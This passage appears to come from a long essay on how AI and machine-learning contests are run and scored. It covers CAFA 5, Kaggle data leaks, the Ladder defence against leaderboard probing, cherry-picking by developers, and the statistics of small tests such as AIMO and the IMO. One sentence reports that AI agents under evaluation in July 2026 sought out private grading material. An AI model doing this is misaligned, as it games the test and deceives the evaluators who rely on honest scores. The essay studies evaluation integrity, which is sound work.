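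CAFA released the proteins in April 2023 and set a deadline of August 21. The organizers then waited for laboratory findings to enter the public databases, and expected to finish the evaluation around January 2024. *ProtBoost* (Chervov, Vakhrushev and colleagues, 2024), the runners-up's account of the contest, reports that teams received 142,246 proteins with known functions for training and had to make predictions for another 141,865. Only a small part of the second group would count, and entrants did not know which part, because it depended on which proteins biologists would report on over the following months.

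Teams could submit five times a day and see a public score based on findings that only the organizers had. Chervov and colleagues raised their public score from 0.47 to 0.62 this way, but scored 0.582 in the final evaluation. They may have tuned their program slightly too closely to the public test, or the later proteins may have been harder. They still came second, behind a team led by Shanfeng Zhu at Fudan University and ahead of the third-place team, which scored 0.573.

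### How CAFA 5 scored a prediction

Entrants chose from about 40,000 terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for protein functions, and gave each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. The terms form a hierarchy, so a protein that binds DNA also has the broader function of binding nucleic acids. *CAFA-evaluator* (Piovesan, Zago and colleagues, 2024) describes the official scoring software, which adds these broader terms automatically. Rarer and more specific terms carry more weight because they are harder to predict.

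The software measures precision, the weighted share of predicted terms that are correct, and recall, the weighted share of correct terms that the program predicted. It combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

For example, suppose "binding" has a weight of 1, "nucleic acid binding" a weight of 2, and "DNA binding" and "RNA binding" weights of 3 each. Laboratory work shows that a protein binds DNA, so the correct terms have a total weight of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A program has predicted "nucleic acid binding" with a confidence of 0.8 and, wrongly, "RNA binding" with a confidence of 0.4.

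If the software counts every prediction with a confidence above 0.3, the program's terms also have a total weight of 6, but only "binding" and "nucleic acid binding" are correct. Precision and recall are both 3/6, so F1 is 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes "RNA binding", which raises precision to 1 and F1 to about 0.67, while recall stays at 0.5. A program can therefore score higher by predicting only general terms that are correct than by adding a specific term that is wrong.

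In the actual contest, the software averaged precision and recall over all the test proteins, then combined the averages into F1. It tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest F1. It did this separately for the three parts of the vocabulary, which cover a protein's molecular function, the biological processes it takes part in and where in the cell it works. The final score was the average of the three. Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers raises every entry's score a little, but the same rule applied to all teams.

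### Some answers were already in print

CAFA 5 had no answer key to steal at the deadline, but a discovery missing from the database may already have been made, because a laboratory may publish a finding months before a curator enters it.

The first- and fourth-place teams' programs both used the text of scientific papers about the proteins. Chervov and colleagues think this worked because papers often describe a protein's function before the database does. A program could therefore score well by finding a published result, without predicting anything that biologists did not yet know. This is useful because curators cannot keep up with the literature, but it is a different skill from working out a protein's function from its sequence.

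In *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, the organizers (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) also tested the predictions on a stricter set of findings that had not been published. They report that the CAFA 5 entries were more accurate than all methods from earlier rounds. They credit newer protein sequence models, better protein structure predictions and the growing number of laboratory findings available for training. The higher scores therefore come partly from better training data, not only from better methods.

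### Freezing a program or freezing its answers

The Konwinski Prize froze entrants' programs because the new issues did not exist yet, so entrants had nothing to answer. In CAFA 5, the proteins were available from the start and only their functions were missing, so teams could make predictions on their own computers and upload them.

This gave CAFA 5's entrants much more freedom. They could use large computers, outside databases and their own judgment, and the organizers did not need to run anything. ProtBoost took 4.5 days to train on a single graphics processor, but another team could have used a hundred. The results therefore measure the quality of a team's predictions, but not the resources used to produce them. The Konwinski Prize tested what a program could do alone on a fixed machine, and its low score reflects those restrictions as well as the difficulty of the issues.

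Other contests can use the same approach if their subject produces new data quickly enough. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest in which entrants predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The organizers tested the final programs on conversations that users had after the deadline. New conversations arrive every day, whereas laboratory findings about a particular protein may take years.

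### What waiting costs

A program can become outdated before the organizers score it. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, while the Konwinski Prize's organizers were still collecting issues, but entrants could not switch to those models. Protein predictors can also become outdated, because biologists add new findings and sometimes withdraw old ones. By the time the organizers publish the results, few people may still choose the systems they tested.

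Waiting longer would give CAFA's organizers more findings to test against. In *LAFA*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the usual wait at four to six months and point out that a correct prediction counts as wrong if no laboratory has confirmed it by then. Scores after a short wait may therefore be too low, especially for programs that predict functions biologists rarely study.

*On the state of protein function prediction*, the report on CAFA 4, covers five years of new findings on 46,205 proteins. The ranking of the methods stayed stable over those years in the traditional tests, but was less stable for proteins that already had some known functions when entries closed and later gained more of the same kind. A few months of new findings may be enough to identify the better methods for previously unstudied proteins, even if their exact scores later change.

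Organizers also have little control over which test items turn up. Programmers might report many simple faults in one quarter and harder ones in the next, and biologists tend to study proteins that interest them or attract funding. If the winning score rises between rounds, the programs may have improved or the new items may have been easier. To distinguish the two, the CAFA 4 report tests methods from three rounds on the same proteins. Predictions had clearly improved, but several older methods still ranked in the top ten in many of the tests. Konwinski's organizers could similarly run an old entry on new issues, since entrants submit complete programs.

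Phan and colleagues have built a service that continuously tests protein predictors in this way. Developers submit a program packaged with everything it needs to run offline. About every eight weeks, when a major database releases new findings, the service scores the predictions each program made before the release. If developers retrain a program on newer data, the service can run both versions and measure how much worse the old one performs because of its outdated training.

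The first trial was small, with three submitted methods, four simple baselines and 7,401 proteins. The team ran the programs only after the findings had appeared, and relied on the programs' training data being older. Phan and colleagues hope to expand the service to about 550,000 proteins. They also want the database's curators to hold back some new findings, so that developers could get a score immediately instead of waiting for the next release.

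## Which kinds of cherry-picking these formats prevent

Waiting for data that does not yet exist, as the Konwinski Prize did, makes it almost impossible to train on the test. But a developer can still make a system look better than it is by choosing what to enter and what to report. In a 2025 post reproduced in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, Terence Tao imagined how the leader of a national olympiad team could do this. The leader could give the students several days, reword the problems, let them search the internet or steer them away from dead ends. The leader could also submit only the best of the six students' solutions to each problem, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The team's score would then mean much less, even though the students wrote every solution.

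The table roughly rates how well five formats prevent the seven kinds of cherry-picking that matter for AI systems. Two of these, training on the test and tuning through repeated submissions, are not strictly cherry-picking because they change the system itself, but they also inflate scores. "Partly" usually means that a rule or limit exists but a determined entrant could get around it.

| Method | ARC Prize and AIMO contests on Kaggle | ARC Prize tests of closed models | First Proof, June 2026 | Game Arena | IMO 2026 |
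|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Tuning through repeated submissions | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reporting the best of many runs | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Entering a special model | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Hidden human help during the test | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Choosing which contests to enter | No | No | No | Mostly | No |
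| Staying silent after a poor result | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

These formats work best against the methods listed first. They prevent the last two only when the organizer chooses the models or publishes every result.

### Leaks in carefully run contests

Keeping the tasks secret helps only if nothing else reveals the answers. Sculley and colleagues describe several leaks in Kaggle's own contests. In the contest on extraterrestrial signals, the file dates revealed the answers, and there was also a subtler leak. The organizers had added artificial signals to real telescope recordings and matched their average and spread to the background. But their code stored the artificial signals as 16-bit numbers, while the recordings used 32-bit numbers. The rounding left tiny differences in the average and spread that were enough to identify the files with a signal.

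In a contest on advertising fraud, the organizers accidentally sorted the data so that positive cases came after negative ones with the same timestamp. In another, on predicting how long AI models take to run, they shuffled two sets of data with the same random seed, so entrants could use the order of one set to help with the other. A few teams in the earthquake contest gained an advantage from the research paper that leaked its test data, even though the paper contained only summary statistics and a graph.

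Leaks through file dates or sorting are less likely in a contest like AIMO, where entrants never see the test files and each problem is a few lines of text, but a careless colleague could do as much damage there as anywhere. Organizers now also have to keep test material secret from the systems being tested, because in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation sought out private grading material. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines that incident.

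### The "gold standard" argument

Sculley and colleagues consider competitions the most rigorous tests available, though they acknowledge that a contest has more ways to go wrong than to go right. They argue that people expect generative AI to handle tasks unlike anything in its training data, so a test has to leave out tasks that are too similar to that data. Traditional machine learning tests instead draw the training and test examples at random from the same source, which suits a spam filter because it has to handle emails much like those it has already seen.

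Once a test is public, nobody can guarantee that a model hasn't been trained on it. Keeping the test secret, however, prevents other researchers from repeating it. Sculley and colleagues would accept that loss because they value trustworthy results over reproducible ones, and they argue that the parallel attempts in a competition make up for some of it.

Under their very strict rule, a test has leaked once anyone sends it to a model over a network. By that standard, ARC Prize's semi-private tasks leaked the first time the foundation used them on a closed model. The rule seems too cautious if it treats a test sent under a zero-retention agreement like one posted online. But an organizer can't check whether a company has kept such an agreement, and a rule that doesn't rely on promises is easier to apply.

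Sculley and colleagues also answer several objections, including that a deadline shuts out good late entries. They reply that combining Kaggle submissions has brought little or no improvement over the top entries, so contests already get nearly everything they can from the data. This argument is less convincing when entries depend on newly released models. In the second AIMO contest, for instance, scores jumped when new models came out, so an earlier deadline would have produced a much lower result.

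Another objection is that only performance in real use matters. The paper's best counterexample is a contest to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade, in which entrants improved predictions by 25% within four weeks. The hosts later confirmed that the methods also worked on much longer RNA sequences. But this is one favourable case, and the paper lists the link between contest results and real-world performance as a subject for future research.

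Nearly all the authors work for Kaggle and recommend that researchers rely more on platforms like it, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They disclose this, and they write openly about Kaggle's leaks, which makes the paper more credible. Hidden tests also require outsiders to trust whoever holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators.

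A more serious weakness is that the argument is mostly about leakage. A contest without leaks can still mislead if companies enter only when they expect to do well. Sculley and colleagues want researchers to combine results from many contests, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. But medicine also has public registers where researchers announce trials in advance, because trials with disappointing results may otherwise go unpublished. The paper's recommendations include nothing similar.

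### How scores reveal hidden answers

An entrant can learn about a hidden test from the scores alone. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a public leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attack has three steps:

1. The entrant submits many sets of random answers. Each gets about half of the questions right, but some do slightly better by luck.
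2. The entrant keeps the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, the entrant takes a majority vote among those sets.

Each of the remaining sets is right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 61% on the public leaderboard but still 50% on new questions. The false gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions.

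This attack would be harder in a code competition, because the entrant submits a program and never sees the questions. Entrants can still learn something from the scores. In the ARC contests up to 2024, teams could use them to infer which kinds of puzzle the hidden set contained.

Each public score tells an entrant only a limited amount about the hidden answers. In the third AIMO contest, a public score could take 51 values, from 0 to 50, so each one revealed at most log₂ 51, or about 5.7 bits. If every answer from 0 to 99,999 is equally likely, the 50 hidden answers contain about 830 bits, so an entrant would need at least 147 daily submissions to learn them all. Overfitting takes far fewer submissions, because an entrant only has to keep whichever settings happen to suit those 50 problems.

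Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a team's best score is 70%. If its next program scores 70.6%, the team still sees 70%, so it cannot tell whether the change helped slightly or made the program worse. If a later program scores 72.3%, the Ladder rounds the score and shows 72%.

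The Ladder makes small lucky gains useless to an attacker. If the organizer shows every score, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the possible error by about 10. Under the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on the error rises by only about a quarter. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) calls the usual practice of showing every score "completely defenseless" against such attacks.

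An entrant with several accounts can partly get around the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Kaggle's rules might keep one person from using many accounts, but teams that publish their programs and scores during a contest create a similar problem, because entrants can learn from each other's feedback.

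The Ladder is also a poor fit for a 50-problem test. Leaving out constant factors, Blum and Hardt's limit on the error is

(log *k*/*n*)^(1/3).

For Nitarach's 42 submissions and 50 problems, this is about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees almost nothing. A more practical version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new and old programs' scores. If the programs differ on 10 of 50 problems, the new one would have to solve four more than the old one for its author to see a new score. That would hide most real improvements, and a private leaderboard is a simpler defence.

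### Overfitting in ordinary Kaggle contests

Most entrants are not trying to attack the leaderboard. To find out how much they overfit in practice, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If entrants had tuned their programs to the public test data, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

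The two scores were usually very close. In most of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average gap was within two percentage points, and gaps went in either direction about equally often. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was typically below one point. One contest had more than 35,000 submissions and still showed no large effect.

Blum and Hardt had found much the same when they applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest. The Ladder hardly changed the ranking because there was little overfitting to correct. They suggest that entrants who only check whether a new program is clearly better than their last one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

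Sculley and colleagues cite the study by Roelofs and colleagues as evidence that public rankings predict private rankings, which goes somewhat further than the study does. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores and left out changes in rank, because close competitors can swap places by chance even if nobody has overfitted.

The finding probably doesn't carry over to contests between language models. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had unusually large gaps, and four of those had small test sets or data from only a few people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but an AIMO leaderboard has only 50 problems. The study also doesn't cover contamination, which is a much bigger concern for models trained on large parts of the web.

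AIMO entrants could submit only once a day. Many of them also chose from the same few open-weight models, which leaves less room for tuning than building a program from scratch.

Someone could test for overfitting by comparing each AIMO team's first submission with its later ones. If the private problems are harder, the gap between public and private scores should be about the same for early and late submissions, but overfitting would widen the gap as a team submits more often. Roelofs and colleagues used Kaggle's published records of past contests, so a similar study of the AIMO contests may be possible.

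### The best of many runs

Many systems produce several answers and choose one. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to students working separately and handing in only the best solution. The comparison is fair for judging how AI systems measure up to students. But if the system itself chooses, without the answer key, choosing well is part of its ability. Choosing an answer is cherry-picking when a person does it after seeing the scores, or when the developer reports only the successful run.

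Kaggle largely prevents entrants from picking the submissions that scored best by making them choose their final submissions before they see any private scores. First Proof's June round allowed one attempt per problem. At the IMO, a company could in principle have run several different systems and submitted the most promising proofs, and the graders would have had no way to know.

Chatbot Arena shows what can happen without such limits. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the main ranking and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image tasks. To find out how much private testing could help, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In both cases, a developer who could withdraw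 the lower score would have moved up the ranking, and in the first case without improving the model.

The company behind the site, now called LMArena, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but testing many copies lets a developer exploit that noise. LMArena also says that any developer could test several versions, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

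The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report two inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fades as users vote on the released model. New votes should indeed reduce a gain that came from luck, so the lasting distortion is probably much smaller than the simulation suggests.

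Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score, forbid withdrawals and limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 is less strict. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. If a developer has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the published score, but readers still don't learn how the other versions did.

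### Special models and hidden help

A company can also enter a system that its customers cannot use. The clearest example is OpenAI's o3-preview, which scored much higher on ARC Prize's puzzles than the o3 the company later released. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model ranked on Chatbot Arena was identical to the one the public could use.

First Proof's June round admitted only systems built on publicly available models, and Game Arena uses models through the same interfaces as ordinary customers. The winning systems in the Kaggle contests are highly specialized, but the winners have to publish them, so anyone can find out what else the systems can do. Excluding unreleased models may leave out the strongest systems. Organizers could instead list unreleased models separately and test the released versions later.

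Organizers can easily prevent hidden human help by running the systems themselves. Nobody can give hints to a program running on one of Kaggle's offline machines, and First Proof ruled out help in its second round by running every system itself. People can still spend months improving a system before the deadline, but everyone knows that they do.

The IMO has much less control. According to Scientific American, IMO president Gregor Dolinar said after the 2025 contest that the organization "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including how much computing the companies used and whether people helped. The 2026 ban on human help still depended on the companies' honesty. In the blog post *IMO 2025*, a grader asks for an arbiter from outside the companies to set and publish the conditions. Tao has said he will not comment on self-reported results if the method was not disclosed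 before the contest.

### Choosing contests and keeping quiet

Even a perfectly run contest says nothing about the contests a company avoided. Suppose that a company has a 30% chance of an impressive result in any one contest. If it enters five and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The company can then advertise that success without saying anything false. No single organizer can prevent this, because each controls only one contest.

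Game Arena largely avoids the problem because its organizers choose which models play and can pick any model that is on sale. However, this gives the choice to Google employees, whose company also competes. ARC Prize can choose less freely because each company must agree not to keep the hidden tasks.

Keeping quiet about a poor result is easier to prevent. Kaggle ranks every team that submits an entry, though a company could presumably compete under an unfamiliar team name. ARC Prize's 30-day limit for publishing a score starts only when the company releases the model, so it doesn't cover a model the company decides not to release, perhaps because it did badly. At the IMO, the companies announce their own results.

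The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) comes closest to a full solution because it has advance registration and a shared leaderboard. Before full registration, it let companies submit a nonbinding form expressing interest. To prevent quiet withdrawals, an organizer would also have to publish the list of registered models before releasing the first task and mark any that did not compete. The list should give each model's exact version and settings so that a company could not switch to a different one later.

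A company that registered for one contest could still avoid others. Companies could commit to a fixed set of contests at the start of a year, but a company that expects mixed results has little reason to do so. Organizers can often test models already on sale without waiting for the company to enter.

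## How much fifty problems or one tournament can show

Even when nobody can choose which results to report, luck can make a system look better or worse than it is. NVIDIA's winning score of 34 out of 50 in the second AIMO contest, for example, has a standard error of about 3.3 problems. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

34 ± 1.96 × 3.3, or about 27.5 to 40.5.

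This formula is only approximate for such a small test. Wilson's method, a standard alternative that is more accurate for small samples, gives 27.1 to 39.6, so 27 to 40 is a reasonable summary.

As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the interval is for the average score over the whole pool of similar problems, not just the 50 in the test. NVIDIA's result is therefore good evidence that its program could solve more than half of such problems, but not that it could solve at least 60% of them. A second test with 50 new problems would have its own error, so the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 4.7 problems. A repeat score anywhere from 25 to 43 would be unsurprising.

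"Similar problems" means roughly what the same mathematicians would write if the organizers asked them for another set, because AIMO's problems are not a random sample from a pool.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game are also related, because they share mechanics, so the sample size should be the 55 private games rather than the much larger number of levels. Tufa Labs' winning score of 72.56% then has a standard error of up to about six percentage points. The standard error is probably smaller, because games can earn partial scores, which vary less than all-or-nothing ones.

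### Twenty-one runs of one program

Contests rarely show how much a program's score would vary if it ran again. But Nitarach submitted one unchanged program to the third AIMO contest 21 times, and Kaggle scored every submission on the same 50 public-leaderboard problems. The scores ranged from 34 to 42 and averaged 39.3, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The program's model chooses its words partly at random, so its eight attempts at a problem differ from run to run, and sometimes a different answer gets the most votes.

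Nitarach also tested more than 20 changes, most of them only once. With the instruction to start by writing code, the program scored 41 at first, then 38 and 34 in the repeats. The average, 37.7, was below the unchanged program's score.

Most of the other results are equally hard to interpret. When Nitarach gave different instructions to some of the eight attempts, the score was 40, 40 and then 38 as the mix became more varied. The paper describes this as a steady decline, but a two-problem difference between single runs is well within what chance could produce. It also calls 1.0 the best temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words), although 0.8 scored 40 in its only run.

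Grouping the runs gives slightly stronger evidence. The five alternative sets of instructions that Nitarach gave to all eight attempts averaged 37.7 over seven runs, about two standard errors below the unchanged program, which is modest evidence that they made it worse. The eight-problem gap between the larger and smaller gpt-oss models is much too big to be luck.

An entrant would need about 45 runs of each version, or three months of daily submissions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of one problem at the usual 5% significance level. In the last days of the second contest, NVIDIA's team was disheartened because its public score had stopped improving. If its program's scores varied as much as Nitarach's, the team could easily have made a small real improvement without seeing it.

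Scores also vary between runs on larger tests. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0, which should remove most of the randomness.

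### New runs and new problems

Repeated runs show only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between two sources of noise, rerunning a model on the same questions and drawing new questions. Suppose one model always solves the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions, and another always solves the same 52. Rerunning them would show no variation, but the second model's lead would still mean little, because another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

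Nitarach's scores make it possible to estimate both kinds of noise. For a program that solves 78.6% of problems on average, the standard deviation for one run on 50 newly drawn problems is

√(50 × 0.786 × 0.214) ≈ 2.9 problems.

This total includes the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.7. Variances add, so the choice of problems contributes

√(2.9² − 1.7²) ≈ 2.3 problems.

The choice of problems contributes more error here than random variation between runs. Averaging 21 runs reduces the total error only from 2.9 to 2.4 problems, and even a thousand runs would not get it below 2.3. Based on the spread between runs, the program's average on these 50 problems is 39.3, give or take 0.7. On similar problems, the average could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 44. Wang criticizes several published tests for reporting only the narrower kind of range.

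The narrower range is sometimes the right one, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only those questions matter.

### The luckiest of 42 submissions

The highest of 42 scores from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.7, that is 3.7 problems. An entrant who used all 42 submissions on Nitarach's unchanged program could therefore expect a best public score of about 43. For 21 runs, the expected best is 42.5, and Nitarach's actual best was 42.

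A separate final scoring corrects for this because the program has to solve different problems in a new run. Any luck that helped it score 43 does not carry over, so it should again average 39.3 on problems of equal difficulty.

The correction is less effective at the top of the table, because the winner has the highest private score among thousands of teams. If 200 teams had programs exactly as good as Nitarach's, and the private problems were equally difficult, the best of the 200 would score about 44. A winning score is therefore likely to overstate the winner's ability, even in a contest without leaks or overfitting.

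A second scoring also doesn't help an entrant who selects the wrong program. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one competitor's record in a Kaggle contest that included number and logic puzzles. The competitor's submission with the best private score, 86.0%, had a public score of only 84.4%, so anyone choosing by public score would have discarded it. A reference model with the highest public score, 85.6%, had a private score of 83.2%. The paper attributes that drop to overfitting, but chance may explain much of it. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, a score of 85% would have a standard error of 1.1 points.

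Scores are much noisier in a contest with only a few tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The contest had 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones, and the organizers tested each team's best public submission on the hidden tasks. In the planning track, the 20 entries averaged 54.0% on the public tasks and 42.7% on the hidden ones. Some of this drop is expected after selecting each team's highest public score, but the hidden tasks also involved new types of equipment.

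In the other track, which tested how well agents carried out a plan, the average score hardly changed, but the correlation between public and hidden rankings was −0.13 among 13 teams. Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores give no information about hidden performance. That claim is too strong, because with so few teams the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Each task was worth about nine percentage points, so the public leader's fall from 72.7% to 45.5% came from solving three fewer tasks.

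The scoring formula also made the ranking uncertain. The winning team finished 0.23 points ahead of the runner-up. The organizers had meant one component to count for 10% of the score, but they measured it from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

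### Differences between machines

Computing resources can also change a score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six levels of memory and processor limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents work through a computer's command line. The model scored six percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

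Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes and did not detectably change the score. Beyond that, the model could use methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

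Nitarach cites the Anthropic experiment to explain part of the variation in AIMO scores. The comparison is loose because Anthropic changed the resources deliberately, while Kaggle gives every entry the same kind of machine. But AIMO programs have a five-hour limit, so a program on a slightly slower machine might complete fewer attempts.

Tests of closed models are probably more exposed to server problems, because the organizer does not control the developer's servers. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect. In First Proof's June round, ProofCouncil lost one of its ten answers to server errors.

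### Two entrants on the same problems

Two scores from the same test are easier to compare than scores from different tests, because neither entrant can benefit from an easier set of problems. Problems that both entrants solve, or both miss, do not help to tell them apart. Suppose that there are 8 problems that only A solves and 5 that only B solves. If the two are equally good, each of these 13 problems is like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5, in either direction, is

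2 × (1287 + 715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1)/2¹³ ≈ 0.58,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 heads. Equally good entrants would therefore produce a split like this more than half the time. This p-value is not the probability that A and B are equally good, and A is still the better guess if someone has to choose.

Pairing the results by problem makes the comparison more precise. If A solved 34 problems and B solved 31, the standard error of the difference would be 4.8 problems if the scores were treated as independent. Pairing reduces it to 3.6, which is still larger than A's three-problem lead.

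The top two teams in the second AIMO contest had exactly these private scores, 34 and 31. An exact test would require the results for each problem, but a three-problem lead can't reach the usual 5% significance level however the results are split:

| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | A's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.09 |
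| 11 | 2 | 9 | 0.02 |

A lead of six is enough only if B solves nothing that A misses.

With more entrants, some pairs will differ by chance. Comparing every pair of the top five teams takes ten tests. If the tests were independent and the teams equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models, so an organizer can first check for good evidence that any of them differ.

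First Proof published its verdicts problem by problem, so anyone can run the test on its June results. They include two problems that only ProofCouncil passed and one that only ChatGPT passed. Three coin tosses always split at least that unevenly, so the p-value is 1.

An IMO has only six problems, so for the difference between two entrants to be significant at the 5% level, one would have to solve all six and the other none. In 2026, RedNote scored 42 points and NVIDIA 30, but the two systems differed on only two problems, which gives a p-value of 0.5. NVIDIA's four complete solutions are compatible with a long-run success rate of anywhere from 22% to 96%. Even six out of six is compatible with a rate as low as 54%.

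These ranges are probably too wide. The IMO deliberately mixes easy, medium and hard problems, so its exams differ less than random samples would. The mix can still be poor, as it was in 2025, when Epoch AI found little to learn from the results.

A single success can still be informative if the problem is hard enough. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. RedNote's proof of Problem 3 is good evidence that its system can solve a problem of that difficulty, but it is not good evidence of how often the system would succeed. Wang adds that once such successes are no longer surprising, a small test of hard problems has to meet the same statistical standards as any other test.

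### More problems, more runs and better records

The most direct remedy is a longer test. Suppose A really is better than B by three problems in 50, and they disagree as often as in the example. A test would then need about 560 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At AIMO's pace of six minutes per problem, testing one entry would take 56 hours.

Adding problems makes a test's results more reliable only if the problems are sound. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Lengthening a test tends to average out random errors, but not the effect of a flaw in 30% of its tasks.

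Longer tests are also harder to keep out of training data. NVIDIA released 200 new olympiad-level problems with *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. For a system that solves two-thirds of such problems, the standard error on all 200 would be about 3 percentage points, compared with 19 on a six-problem IMO. But the problems are now public, so developers can train on them.

Running every entry several times is simpler, because it needs no new problems. In one of Miller's examples, with question difficulty spread evenly, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For Nitarach's program, the limit is only about one-third, probably because voting among eight attempts already removes some of the randomness.

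Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make scores more stable. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The score no longer changes between runs, so averaging several runs doesn't help, and the variance from the choice of questions triples.

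Repeated runs help most when the comparison is paired. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models run once each must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to reach the 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and adding many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

**Results for each problem.** A paired comparison needs a record of which entrant solved which problem. Organizers could keep the problem text secret by publishing a record that identifies problems only by number. They should wait until the contest ends, because publishing it earlier would give entrants far more information than a total score does. Wang recommends publishing results from several runs per question where possible, which also makes run noise much easier to measure. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of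 run noise based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers.

*MathArena* (2025) tests models on newly released mathematics contests, runs each model four times per problem and publishes the answers. It also reports a range for each model's rank. To compare two models, it randomly swaps their results on individual problems many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

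Over four contests with 143 problems in total, OpenAI's o3 averaged 87.6%, o4-mini 87.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.2%. The standard error of each average is a little under three points, so there is no clear winner. Someone who looked at only one contest could have concluded otherwise, because o3 was almost six points ahead of the other two in one contest and five points behind both in another.

Each of AIMO's winning scores belongs to a different program, so pooling them would not measure any one program more precisely. The organizers could instead run earlier winners on each new set of problems, much as the CAFA 4 report did with older protein predictors. Any two winners would then have attempted the same problems on the same machine.

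### A fair prize and a precise measurement

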